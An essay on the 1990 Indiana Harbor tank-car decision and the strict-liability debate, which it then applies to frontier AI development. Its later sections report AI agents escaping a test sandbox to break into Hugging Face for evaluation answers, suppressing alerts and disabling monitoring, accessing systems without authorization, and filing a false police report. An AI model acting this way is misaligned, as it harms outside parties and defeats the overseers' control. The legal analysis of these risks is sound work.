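# Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid and strict liability for frontier AI

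## What did the court decide in 1990, and why?

In October 1990, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled on who should pay to clean up a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railroad tank car in suburban Chicago. Judge Richard Posner (1990), in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, wrote for the three-judge panel that the company shipping the chemical owed nothing unless the railroad could prove the company had been careless. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, called the opinion standard teaching in courses around the country, and Bogus (2023), in *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History*, acknowledged its enormous influence while attacking its reasoning. The case is also a starting point for asking whether companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time,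 should pay for harm they took reasonable care to avoid.

The case belongs to tort law, which governs when people can sue whoever caused them an injury or loss. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the defendant pays only if the harm came from a failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for reasonable care, which Sykes summarizes as B < PL. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

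Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm an activity causes, however careful the defendant was. Blasting is the usual example. In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a Brooklyn garage. The garage owner sued over the wrecked building but did not try to prove that the contractors had been careless. New York's highest court held that blasters must pay for damage to their neighbors anyway, because blasting carries a substantial risk no matter how much care is taken. The judges stressed that they were deciding who bears the cost of blasting, not whether to forbid it.

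To decide which activities belong with blasting, many courts turn to the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of US common law, which binds only where a state's courts adopt it. Under section 519 of the Second Restatement, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity is strictly liable, though only for the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous in the first place. Section 520 gives six factors for identifying such an activity:

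- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property;
- (b) a likelihood that the resulting harm will be great;
- (c) the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
- (d) the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- (e) the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it goes on;
- (f) the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

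No formula combines the six factors, and an activity can qualify as abnormally dangerous without meeting all of them. The trial judge and the appeals court both applied these factors but reached opposite conclusions.

### The leak at Blue Island

District Judge Moran's (1987) trial court opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* gives the fullest account of the accident. American Cyanamid, a major chemical manufacturer, made acrylonitrile, the raw material of acrylic fibers. The liquid is poisonous and can cause cancer, and a spark will ignite its vapor at 30 degrees Fahrenheit or above. Federal rules let a cargo plane carry ten gallons of gasoline but only a quart of acrylonitrile.

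On January 2, 1979, Cyanamid loaded about 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased tank car at its plant in Avondale, Louisiana, for shipment to another of its plants in New Jersey. Under the lease, Cyanamid had to inspect the car for defects and either make running repairs or send it back. The Missouri Pacific Railroad hauled the car north and, on the morning of January 9, left the train in the Blue Island yard of the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, a small switching line south of Chicago. Conrail was to collect the car there and take it east. The train had 91 cars, 27 of which held flammable materials. Indiana Harbor's employees made a routine walking inspection and found nothing wrong.

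At about 12:30 that afternoon two of them saw liquid pouring from the bottom of Cyanamid's car. The outlet pipe, which had been welded at some point, had broken at the weld, and its lower part was dangling from a chain. A valve further up should still have held the liquid back. Its control was in a box on top of the car. Cyanamid had sealed the box at loading, and the seal was intact. When workers opened the box, they found the valve open, one nut missing and another loose. They stopped the leak by turning the control wheel half a turn. Moran thought the valve had either been open when the car left Louisiana or worked open during the trip, and that the weight of the liquid then pressed on the weld until it broke.

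Between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons of acrylonitrile escaped, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes temporarily. The state environmental agency regarded any concentration above 10 parts per million in groundwater as highly unsafe; the first readings under the yard were 8,000. Indiana Harbor had to pump out the water and replace it, and the cleanup cost $981,022.75. It sued Cyanamid for the money, claiming that Cyanamid had been negligent in maintaining the car and that moving acrylonitrile in bulk through metropolitan Chicago was an abnormally dangerous activity, for which Cyanamid was strictly liable.

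### The trial judge's ruling

Indiana Harbor asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on strict liability alone. Moran questioned why, since the negligence claim looked very solid. It was hard to see how a prudent manufacturer could ship a toxic liquid in a car with a loose valve control and a weld on a part that had to bear pressure. But fault did not matter to the motion, because strict liability does not require it.

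The condition of the tank car did not affect the strict liability question. Indiana Harbor wanted to describe the activity as shipping acrylonitrile in a defective tank car, which would have made the danger easy to show. Moran refused, because an Illinois appeals court had held in *Fallon v. Indian Trail School* (1986) that an activity must be dangerous in its "normal or nondefective state". Under that rule, a court considers the danger of the activity itself, so the issue would have been the same if a tornado had tipped the car over. Cyanamid argued that the poor state of the valve showed that reasonable care would have prevented the spill. Moran observed that this came very close to admitting negligence, and that a defendant's own negligence is no defense to strict liability.

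The court gave the most weight to factor (e), whether the activity is inappropriate to its place. In the Restatement's sense, an activity is inappropriate if an accident there is likely to do much more harm than the same accident elsewhere, even if the activity is neither wrong nor careless. An example is storing a large amount of gasoline in a crowded city rather than in empty country. The Blue Island yard adjoined a residential area, and the spill threatened the water supply of several communities.

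On factor (c), Moran accepted Cyanamid's evidence that spills are fairly unlikely when people take reasonable care. But a hidden defect or catastrophic weather can still derail a carefully run train and cause a spill. Spilled acrylonitrile can burn or explode, give off harmful fumes, or poison soil and water. In this case, no spark had reached the other 26 cars of flammable cargo. Moran reasoned that when the possible harm is that great, an activity carries a high degree of risk unless the chance of an accident is almost nil.

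Cyanamid also argued that shipping acrylonitrile is a matter of common usage because it happens nearly every day. Moran read factor (d) as concerning how many people take part in an activity, regardless of how often they do it, and very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile by tank car. He also rejected the argument that the chemical was useful, because factor (f) concerns value to the community that bears the danger. Acrylonitrile plants mattered to Louisiana's economy, but that did not benefit the people living around the yard.

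Moran found all six factors present and awarded Indiana Harbor the full $981,022.75. Cyanamid argued that the railroad was slow to find and stop the leak, but mere carelessness by the victim does not reduce damages under strict liability. Cyanamid also argued that the railroad accepted the danger by taking a car it knew contained acrylonitrile, but Moran answered that nobody at the yard could have known about a bad valve under an unbroken seal.

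### Posner's reversal

The suit was in federal court because the parties came from different states, so the judges had to apply Illinois law. When a state's highest court has not ruled on a question, federal judges must predict how it would rule. Two Illinois appellate decisions seemed to help the railroad because both said Moran had held in 1981 that transporting acrylonitrile through Chicago was abnormally dangerous. Posner pointed out that Moran had only declined to dismiss the claim that year, so the question was still new in Illinois. Both sides agreed that the Illinois Supreme Court would follow section 520 and that the answer was a matter of law, so the appeals court did not have to defer to Moran's conclusion.

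Posner took his model of strict liability from *Guille v. Swan*, an 1822 New York case. A man went up in a hot-air balloon and accidentally landed in a vegetable garden in New York City. A crowd rushed in to rescue him and trampled the vegetables. The garden's owner sued and won, although the balloonist had not been careless, since nobody at the time could land a balloon on a chosen spot. All six factors favored strict liability. A bad landing was likely, it could have hurt people in the crowd, and care could not prevent it. Few people went ballooning, and as recreation it had no great value to offset the danger. The balloonist could also have flown over the thinly settled land around the city instead.

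Posner therefore reordered the factors, beginning with (c). If people can avoid an accident by being careful, the threat of negligence liability is enough to make them careful. Some accidents happen despite all due care, and the only way to have fewer of them is to move the activity, which is the concern of factor (e), or to do less of it, which Posner linked to (f). Strict liability gives defendants an incentive to make these changes, whereas negligence law does not, because a careful defendant owes nothing. The greater the chance and size of the harm, (a) and (b), the more a court should want such changes. Common usage, (d), is a clue because an activity as ordinary as driving is probably either not thought very hazardous or can be done more safely. Blasting is a good example of the scheme, since a demolition firm that must pay for all the damage it causes has reason to consider a wrecking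 ball instead. Moran had put place first, but in Posner's version it matters mainly for accidents that care can't prevent.

Posner thought due care could have prevented the spill at Blue Island. Acrylonitrile does not eat through the valves of a properly maintained car, so he concluded that carelessness had caused the leak, not the chemical itself. The carelessness might have been that of the leasing company, Cyanamid, Missouri Pacific, Indiana Harbor itself (in failing to notice the broken lid), or several of them. Moran had noted that moving large quantities of anything involves some risk, which Posner called a truism. He considered the relevant risk to be that of a spill when everyone uses due care, and as far as he could tell from the record or any other source, that risk was negligible.

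The two judges disagreed most sharply over the residual risk, the risk that remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Neither had a figure for it. Moran thought it was enough that careful railroads still have derailments, given the harm a spill could do. Posner knew the cause of only one leak and had no evidence of spills that care would not have prevented. He resolved the doubt against the railroad because he treated negligence as the normal rule and strict liability as an exception that the plaintiff has to justify. Chemical trade associations supporting Cyanamid had warned the court that Moran's ruling would have devastating effects on the industry if it stood. Posner replied that if care prevents the vast majority of spills, strict liability would raise insurance rates only slightly.

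The railroad's best precedent was *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, a 1972 decision in which the Washington Supreme Court held a transporter strictly liable after its gasoline truck exploded and killed a motorist. One reason was that the explosion had destroyed any evidence of negligence, so without strict liability the victim's side would have recovered nothing. At Blue Island the evidence survived, including evidence that a nut was missing. Posner also reasoned that highways have so many hazards that a gasoline truck might plausibly blow up even if its driver did everything right, and the railroad had not shown that a tank car of acrylonitrile was comparable.

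He also worried about how far Moran's reasoning would extend. Acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd in hazard among the 125 hazardous materials railroads carried in the greatest volume. Indiana Harbor's lawyer conceded at argument that if the shipper of acrylonitrile was strictly liable, so were the shippers of the 52 materials ranked above it, including gasoline, and quite possibly those of the 72 ranked below.

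That left Moran's strongest factor, the place. Strict liability would encourage sending the chemical by another route, but Posner doubted that a better one existed. Railroads run through hubs, and the hubs are in metropolitan areas. In 1983 Chicago's yards handled the third-highest volume of hazardous shipments in the country, and East St. Louis, also in Illinois, handled the second-highest. A detour is often longer or uses worse track, and either raises the chance of an accident. If a rural route halved the harm from a spill but tripled the chance of one, the expected harm (the probability of a spill multiplied by the harm it would do) would go up by half. Posner also suggested that the inappropriate land use at Blue Island might be the housing, and compared it to building a home between the runways at Chicago's O'Hare airport.

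### Shippers and carriers

Posner saw a "deep flaw" in the choice of defendant. The defendant in *Guille* was flying the balloon, and the defendant in *Siegler* was hauling the gasoline, but Cyanamid was a shipper. It had made the chemical and handed it to a carrier, which ran the trains. A shipper may specify a route in the paperwork, but Posner thought it unrealistic to expect chemical companies to become students of railroading.

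Sykes suggests a possible reason Indiana Harbor sued Cyanamid, the shipper. Under the usual rule, common carriers such as railroads are not strictly liable for dangerous freight, because they have no right to refuse lawful goods. But Posner was not persuaded that the shipper should be strictly liable instead.

This reasoning rested on a more general proposition, which courts have since quoted, that abnormal dangerousness is a property "not of substances, but of activities". Acrylonitrile is toxic everywhere, but the activity at issue was transporting it by rail through populated areas. A manufacturer is not engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands, even if the danger is foreseeable. Posner allowed for one possible exception. If Cyanamid could have prevented accidents by making a less hazardous substitute, there would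 be an argument for holding manufacturers strictly liable for accidents during shipment. The railroad had not suggested that Cyanamid could do this, and Posner declined to say how strong the argument would be.

Cyanamid did not fit the description of a passive shipper very well. It had leased the car, loaded it and, it appeared, agreed by contract to maintain it. Posner acknowledged this and said such a company might be called a "shipper-transporter". But neither Moran nor the railroad's lawyer had relied on the distinction, so he treated the point as waived. He also doubted that it would have changed the result, since a company that takes an active part in transportation takes on a duty of care and can be sued for negligence if it breaches that duty.

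### The holding

The court, predicting how Illinois law would treat the question, held that Indiana Harbor had not made the case for strict liability against a shipper of acrylonitrile by rail through a metropolitan area. Posner limited the ruling to this suit and the way Indiana Harbor had argued it. He left open whether shippers of more hazardous cargo, such as bombs, might be strictly liable. He also saw no need for a trial on the question, because Indiana Harbor had not identified any further facts it wanted to prove.

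The ruling left open whether Cyanamid had been negligent. Moran had dismissed the negligence claim only to allow an appeal, and Cyanamid conceded that the claim must be reinstated if the strict liability claim failed. The court therefore reversed the $981,022.75 judgment and returned the case to the district court for further proceedings on negligence. Posner hoped the parties would now settle their long-running dispute.

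## Is the reasoning sound, and is it still the test?

Posner's argument depends on a distinction between how carefully people carry on an activity and how much of it they do, including whether they do it at all. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, worked out the consequences in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), and Sykes credits him with the term "activity level" for the amount. As Posner noted, negligence law gives a careful defendant no reason to do less of the activity.

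Suppose an operator earns $3,000 from hauling a tank car through a city, after paying for all reasonable care. The trip still carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a spill that would do $5 million of harm to bystanders, an expected loss of $5,000. Under negligence, a careful operator isn't liable for that harm, so it makes the trip, which leaves the operator and the bystanders together $2,000 worse off on average. Under strict liability, the operator would bear the expected $5,000 loss, so it would cancel the trip.

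Now suppose that reasonable care cuts the chance of a spill to 1 in a million. The expected loss is then $5, so the operator makes the trip under either rule and the choice of rule hardly matters. Posner made this argument about acrylonitrile. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on the size of the residual risk, and neither he nor Moran had a figure for it.

### Precautions that courts can't check

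The example assumes that a court can tell whether the operator took reasonable care. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell argued that courts often can't. A construction firm might keep an old crane because it knows an injured person would struggle to prove the need for a new one. If the firm must pay for every crane accident, it will compare the price of a new crane with the harm the crane would prevent, and no one has to prove in court that the firm needed one.

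Rail transport of dangerous materials is one of Shavell's main examples. The risk depends on how well railroads train staff, how closely engineers watch their speed and the track, how workers seal the tank cars, where the holding yards are, and how much companies spend on newer cars. Shavell doubted that courts could police so many precautions. Strict liability would also raise shipping prices, and buyers might then switch to barges or pipelines, find a nearer supplier, or use a less dangerous material. Posner focused mostly on rerouting, the change that was easiest to argue against.

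This weakens Posner's central finding. He considered the risk of a spill when everyone uses due care and judged it negligible. Shavell would measure the risk that remains when people take as much care as courts in practice require. That risk may be much larger, because a company gains nothing in court from a precaution that no one will examine. Posner may still have been right about acrylonitrile. But even if well-maintained tank cars almost never leak, the threat of negligence suits may not be enough to keep them well maintained.

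### What victims can do

Sykes agreed with Posner that the choice of liability rule matters little when care removes the danger. But he disputed Posner's claim that a large residual risk favors strict liability, arguing that it only means more money is at stake in the choice. Under either rule, someone bears the loss and so has a reason to avoid it. Sykes borrowed an example from the economist Ronald Coase, in which a rancher's cattle stray into a farmer's crops. If the rancher must always pay, the farmer has no reason to plant something else or farm a different field.

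Strict liability can therefore give the worse result in the tank car example. Suppose the trip earns $3,000 and carries an expected loss of $5,000, but everything at risk belongs to one warehouse owner beside the track, who could move it out of reach for $2,000. Under negligence, the owner bears the risk and moves the goods, the train runs, and the two together gain $1,000. Under strict liability, the owner can count on compensation and leaves the goods where they are, so the operator cancels the trip and the $1,000 is lost. The operator could pay the owner to move the goods, but such a deal is hard to reach with a whole neighborhood.

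Courts can reduce the problem by cutting the damages of careless victims. Moran followed the older rule, under which a victim's mere carelessness does not reduce damages. More recently, several courts have divided the loss according to fault, and the Third Restatement, the American Law Institute's newer summary, takes the same position. This helps when the carelessness is obvious, but a court is no better at judging whether too many people live near a rail yard than whether too many tank cars pass through it.

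For Sykes, the choice of rule depends on whose unexamined behavior matters more, and theory alone can't answer that. Strict liability made sense in *Guille v. Swan*, the balloon case, because only the balloonist was likely to change his behavior. No New Yorker would have given up gardening because a balloon might land there. At Blue Island, Sykes thought strict liability might improve shippers' behavior more than negligence would improve the neighbors', but he considered any answer pure speculation.

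Shavell was more confident that injurers' behavior usually matters more than victims'. People who might be hurt or killed already have a strong reason to protect themselves, whatever a court would later award them, and someone living near a railroad can do little about a derailment. He made an exception for harm that is mainly to property. So Sykes is right that residual risk alone doesn't settle the matter, but how much his point matters depends on who the victim is. It matters little for the 3,000 people who had to leave their homes, and more for Indiana Harbor, which ran the yard where the car was standing and was suing over a cleanup bill.

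### Place and value

Sykes also thought that the section 520 test should not include factor (e), whether the activity suits its place, or factor (f), whether its value outweighs its dangers. To decide that a shipment is in the wrong place, a court must compare the risk there with the cost and risk of the alternatives. Courts make the same comparison when they decide whether someone was negligent, so a court that can do it well could simply hold that choosing the place was negligent. In Sykes's reading, Posner compared the possible routes, concluded in effect that sending chemicals through Chicago was reasonable, and counted this as a reason against strict liability. Weighing an activity's value against its dangers is also a negligence inquiry, in which the precaution is giving up the activity.

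The criticism is right about factors (e) and (f), but strict liability can still be justified as a way to control activity levels. Courts could in principle hold a company negligent for carrying on an activity at all, but Shavell notes that such claims are uncommon and suggests that courts lack the information to judge them. Under strict liability courts don't need that information, because the company has to pay for the harm and decides for itself whether the activity is still worth doing. Factors (e) and (f) bring the problem back, because they require a judge to decide whether the activity is worth doing before imposing strict liability.

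Factor (f) and the chemical industry's warnings to the Seventh Circuit both reflect the worry that strict liability will suppress useful activities. Shavell replied that society gains if a company cuts back an activity because it can't cover the harm. He qualified this for activities that benefit people who don't pay for them. If a blasting job does $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits, the blaster should ideally pay $4,000. Strict liability would charge $5,000 and negligence would charge nothing, and which rule comes closer to the ideal depends on the amounts. Shavell would combine strict liability with a subsidy equal to the outside benefits.

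### The railroad's own part

Sykes would have decided the case on assumption of risk, a defense against people who knowingly expose themselves to a danger. Indiana Harbor knew that the car contained acrylonitrile, and it charged for handling such cargo. It was also moving acrylonitrile through a populated area, the activity it called abnormally dangerous. Sykes argued that, on the railroad's own theory, every company in the shipping chain was strictly liable, and Indiana Harbor could at most ask the others to share the cost.

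Moran had rejected the defense partly because a common carrier probably had no choice about taking the car. Sykes answered that the railroad could still set a price that covered the risk. The liability rule may make little difference among companies that deal with one another. If shippers have to pay for more accidents, railroads can charge less for carriage, and vice versa. This adjustment works only if the companies understand the risks, and Sykes thought it unclear whether Cyanamid or the railroads knew more about leaks that happen without carelessness.

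Posner declined to rule on the assumption-of-risk defense. If he had relied on it, Cyanamid would still have won on strict liability, but the ruling would have covered only plaintiffs who took part in the activity. A family living beside the yard had no contract with Cyanamid and no chance to charge for the risk. As Sykes says, assumption of risk is a simpler ground for the result, but it is also a narrower one. Sykes still called the outcome sensible, because negligence is the default in American tort law and the facts gave little reason to depart from it.

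### Back in the trial court

Although Posner believed that carelessness had caused the leak, the railroad couldn't win its negligence claim without a trial. In 1991, the district court refused Indiana Harbor's request for summary judgment on that claim. Sykes reports that Cyanamid had argued, with some evidence, that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car.

Someone harmed by something that several companies have handled may be able to show that somebody must have been careless, but not who it was. Courts sometimes infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, but it is hard to apply that inference to one company when several had control.

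Under Posner's approach, such a victim can lose the strict liability claim because care by everyone would have prevented the accident, and then lose the negligence claim because the victim can't identify the careless party. Posner distinguished *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, the gasoline truck case, because the evidence at Blue Island survived. The 1991 ruling suggests that surviving evidence may not be enough to identify the careless party. In Posner's favor, a negligence rule gives victims a reason to look for whoever was at fault, while a railroad that can always collect from the shipper has no reason to investigate other railroads. But that advantage disappears when the search can't succeed. Sykes did not think the problem of proof justified strict liability by itself, though he faulted Posner for leaving it out.

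### Posner's influence

In *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History*, Carl Bogus objects largely to what later courts have done with the opinion. He calls Posner a genius but says the reasoning is deeply flawed. In his account, Posner implied that strict liability should rarely displace negligence, even for businesses that impose high risks on outsiders. Bogus wants to revive strict liability, which courts that take this approach avoid by declining to classify activities as abnormally dangerous.

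He is right about the direction of the opinion, but it is less clear how much of the later narrowing Posner caused. Sykes saw the result as consistent with modern American courts' broader resistance to expanding strict liability. Shavell blames a different limit, the requirement that an activity be uncommon, and traces it to the first Restatement in 1938.

Posner was sometimes open to liability without fault. In *Konradi v. United States*, also decided in 1990, a rural mail carrier had killed a man while driving to work, and the court had to decide whether the government might be liable as the carrier's employer. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence on the job even if the employer did nothing wrong. Posner reasoned that the reach of this rule should depend on whether liability would lead employers to make useful changes in their activities, and he let the claim go forward. He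 applied the same idea about activity levels as in *Indiana Harbor*, this time in the plaintiff's favor.

In *The Judicial Posner on Negligence versus Strict Liability* (2007), a tribute to Posner in his twenty-fifth year on the bench, David Rosenberg wondered how a scholar who relished provoking the legal establishment reconciled this with the role of a judge. He looked for clues in *Indiana Harbor*, which he considered both important and problematic. His question is more about Posner's two careers than about the liability rule, but Sykes suggests a partial answer. Posner had to apply what he believed to be Illinois law, and it was perhaps artful of him to work faithfully through factors that Sykes thinks useless and still reach the right result. That may excuse Posner, but it gives other courts no reason to keep the factors.

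### The newer test

The Third Restatement has a shorter test in section 20, published in 2010. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care;
- it is not in common usage.

The first condition combines factors (a), (b) and (c) of section 520 and is close to Posner's view of residual risk. The second is factor (d). The drafters dropped (e) and (f), and their commentary lists the criticisms that led them to remove (f). They thought location mattered at most as evidence of the size of the risk and whether the activity is common. Sykes welcomed these deletions but thought even a decision based on the shorter list was "doomed to intellectual failure", since neither condition takes account of how victims will behave.

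Common usage matters more now that it is a requirement rather than one factor among six. As Shavell explains, the commentary treats an activity as common if a large fraction of the community does it, as with driving. But a single company's activity can also count if it is pervasive, as when its gas pipes or power lines run throughout a town. Courts have found that operating a dam, spraying pesticides and transporting hazardous substances are common, although they have sometimes ruled the other way on activities such as spraying. Moran had looked only at how few people ship acrylonitrile by the tank car.

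Shavell would abolish the requirement that an activity be uncommon. If strict liability would lead one blasting firm to train its workers better, it would do the same for each of a hundred firms. Exempting common activities also leaves the law weakest where accidents happen most often. In 2015, vehicles killed 5,376 pedestrians in the United States, where drivers are liable only for negligence. Shavell found no other country that limits strict liability in this way. In England's *Cambridge Water* case (1994), the court said that storing chemicals would not be exempt merely because it was common in the industry. The tannery in that case escaped liability because it could not have foreseen the pollution.

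Posner had defended common usage as a clue that an activity is safe or can be made safe. Sykes called this speculation. The clue is also unnecessary under section 20, because a plaintiff who satisfies the first condition has already shown that the activity is dangerous even when everyone takes care.

Indiana Harbor would probably have found section 20 harder to meet. Its strongest point, the danger of a spill in that particular place, would count only as evidence of the size of the risk, and the railroad would also have to show that the activity was not in common usage. But Cyanamid could no longer argue that its chemical's value weighed against strict liability.

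State law decides which test applies. Posner was only predicting Illinois law, and the Illinois Supreme Court can reject his prediction. Courts in other states can follow him if they find him persuasive, and a legislature can replace either test by statute. In a state that uses section 520, a plaintiff can still argue, as Moran did, that the place or the scale of the possible harm should count for more than Posner allowed. In a state that adopts section 20, a plaintiff who can't show a highly significant residual risk loses on strict liability, even if the court disagrees with Posner.

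## Could training or deploying frontier AI count as abnormally dangerous?

A state court could decide this without a new statute, because judges determine which activities are abnormally dangerous and can add new ones. The court would first have to define the activity. Frontier developers train a model on large amounts of text, train it further to improve its abilities, test it internally and then deploy it to the public. During the first stage, the model has little chance to harm outsiders. In later training and testing, a company may let the model work as an agent, using tools and carrying out tasks with little human direction. An agent can do harm if it reaches other people's computers. Deployment adds the risk that users will misuse the model.

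The most useful test case so far comes from internal testing. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the evaluation's answers and reported that they had accessed five customer datasets.

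### How large is the risk?

A plaintiff could start by citing developers' own statements about the risk. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, in which four nonprofits sue the leading AI companies, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He put the risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Statements like this make it hard for a developer to call the danger unforeseeable. But a forecast about AI as a whole does not measure the chance that one company's test or release will injure someone.

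Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. If a court held that frontier training was abnormally dangerous because a model might help someone build a biological weapon, Hugging Face could not use that ruling to recover for a break-in. It would need a finding that testing agents with advanced hacking skills carries a high risk of break-ins.

There is some evidence that it could. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The nonprofits list other incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database by an OpenAI agent and a false report to the Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model. But 80 is a count, not a rate, and 80 losses of control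 in a thousand tests would indicate a much higher risk than 80 in ten million. Moran, who treated almost any chance of a very great harm as a high risk, might have found the count sufficient. Posner would have asked how many of the 80 would have happened if OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

### Would reasonable care have prevented the break-in?

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argued that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that "cannot be fully mitigated". Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, reasoned that models are rapidly getting better at hacking, while guardrails on such complex and unpredictable systems will always be imperfect. He called the OpenAI case a perfect example, but he also described it as the test of an advanced model with few safeguards, so the accident is weak evidence of what happens with many. "Cannot be fully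 mitigated" is also too low a standard, because almost every activity leaves some risk. Posner dismissed that point as a truism, and section 20 requires a highly significant risk.

California accuses OpenAI of carelessness. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI for using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes, during experiments and training, the protections it puts on its public models. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days afterward. If all this is true, a court following Posner could easily conclude that negligence suits can deal with the problem.

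OpenAI's public reply complicates that answer. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may help against a charge of negligence. But if careful labs have the same problem, a plaintiff can cite it as a risk that remains despite reasonable care. Cyanamid faced a similar difficulty when it blamed the spill on a lack of care. OpenAI could avoid this difficulty by showing both that it took reasonable care and that little risk remained, but that is harder to do after 80 incidents.

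In *The case for AI liability*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) thinks negligence law will leave much of the danger unaddressed. He expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with such abilities at all, given the current state of safety knowledge. He compares this to a case in which an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Under negligence, a developer that follows all the best practices owes its victims nothing, even if those practices still leave the model unreliable.

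Weil also imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities with phishing emails and covers its tracks. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Posner could accept this reasoning and still disagree with Weil about how many AI accidents can't be prevented with care.

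For Hugging Face, the evidence that would matter most is practical:

- **Isolation.** After the attack, OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. If those measures were affordable in July and would have held the agents, the break-in looks like negligence.
- **Later escapes.** If agents keep getting out after OpenAI and other labs have made such changes, the case for residual risk becomes much stronger.
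- **Monitoring.** Prompt detection might have ended the attack early. But Boone reports California's allegation that OpenAI's internally deployed agents proved able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so watching more closely may not be enough.
- **The need to remove safeguards.** A company may have to switch off a model's protections to learn what it can do. If so, removing them was not careless in itself, and everything depended on containment.

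### Is a misaligned model defective?

Under Illinois law, courts judge an activity in its normal, nondefective state, which is why Moran disregarded the tank car's condition. A developer could invoke the same rule by arguing that a misaligned model, one that acts in ways its developer did not intend, is like the car with the loose valve. On that argument, the court would have to consider a model that behaves as intended and disregard the break-in.

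The comparison works only if someone knows how to build a version without the defect. A mechanic could have repaired Cyanamid's car. The nonprofits allege that developers have no reliable method of controlling their models, and California alleges that OpenAI's models do not behave predictably. If that is true of frontier models generally, misalignment is a normal part of the activity.

The test environment is a better match for the tank car. The model would then be the acrylonitrile, and a court could say that a sound container makes even a dangerous substance safe to handle. But Posner noted that acrylonitrile does not eat through sound valves, whereas some AI agents can look for weak points in whatever contains them. OpenAI said that its agents had discovered a previously unknown vulnerability on their way into Hugging Face's servers. If agents can also find a way out of a test environment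 that competent engineers thought secure, the danger comes partly from the agents themselves. This is the strongest argument that Posner's reasoning might favor strict liability for testing such agents.

An argument that the model was defective belongs to products liability, which is a separate claim from abnormally dangerous activity. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over harm to people in Florida and pleaded strict liability for a design defect, alleging that ChatGPT was already defective when it left the company's control. Hugging Face would have trouble using that theory because OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face. To show that an activity is abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face would have to prove a danger that remains even when nothing is defective.

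### Who carries on the activity?

Only a few companies train frontier models. Moran looked at how many people took part in an activity, and by that measure training and testing these models are at least as uncommon as shipping acrylonitrile by tank car. More than a billion people use AI, but that doesn't seem to make every use common, since asking a chatbot for help is a different activity from running hundreds of agents with hacking skills.

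A developer would compare its model to gas pipes and power lines, which can count as common because they are pervasive. A model that serves hundreds of millions of people seems to count as common too, so a claim about public deployment would probably fail under section 20. In a state that uses section 520, common usage would count against the plaintiff but would not settle the case.

Developers could also argue that training, testing and deployment form a single, common activity, because nobody can deploy a model without training and testing it first. The same reasoning would make blasting common, since millions of people drive through tunnels made with dynamite, but blasting is still the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. The precedents on hazardous cargo are a bigger problem for plaintiffs, because some courts have called transporting it common even though few companies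 do it.

### Location and social value

Moran's question, whether an accident would do much more harm here than elsewhere, applies to AI even though section 520's factor on place seems ill suited to software. An escaped agent can reach Hugging Face from a connected machine but very little from one with no route to the internet. Posner doubted that the railroads had a better route, but OpenAI's plan for more isolated test environments suggests that OpenAI did have an alternative. Sykes would answer that choosing the wrong place is simply negligence. The objection is a good one here, because a court can compare two test environments more easily than two rail networks. Isolation would be of little use for deployed agents, since their users often want them to work on the internet.

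Social value favors the developers. Even California says in its complaint that AI has great potential for scientific breakthroughs, economic growth and defense against cyberattacks. Moran counted only value to the community that bears the danger, but that limit matters less for a technology that people use almost everywhere. Testing also has value because it lets a company find out what a model can do before releasing it. A court applying section 520 would weigh this social value against the plaintiff, but section 20 leaves it out.

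### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

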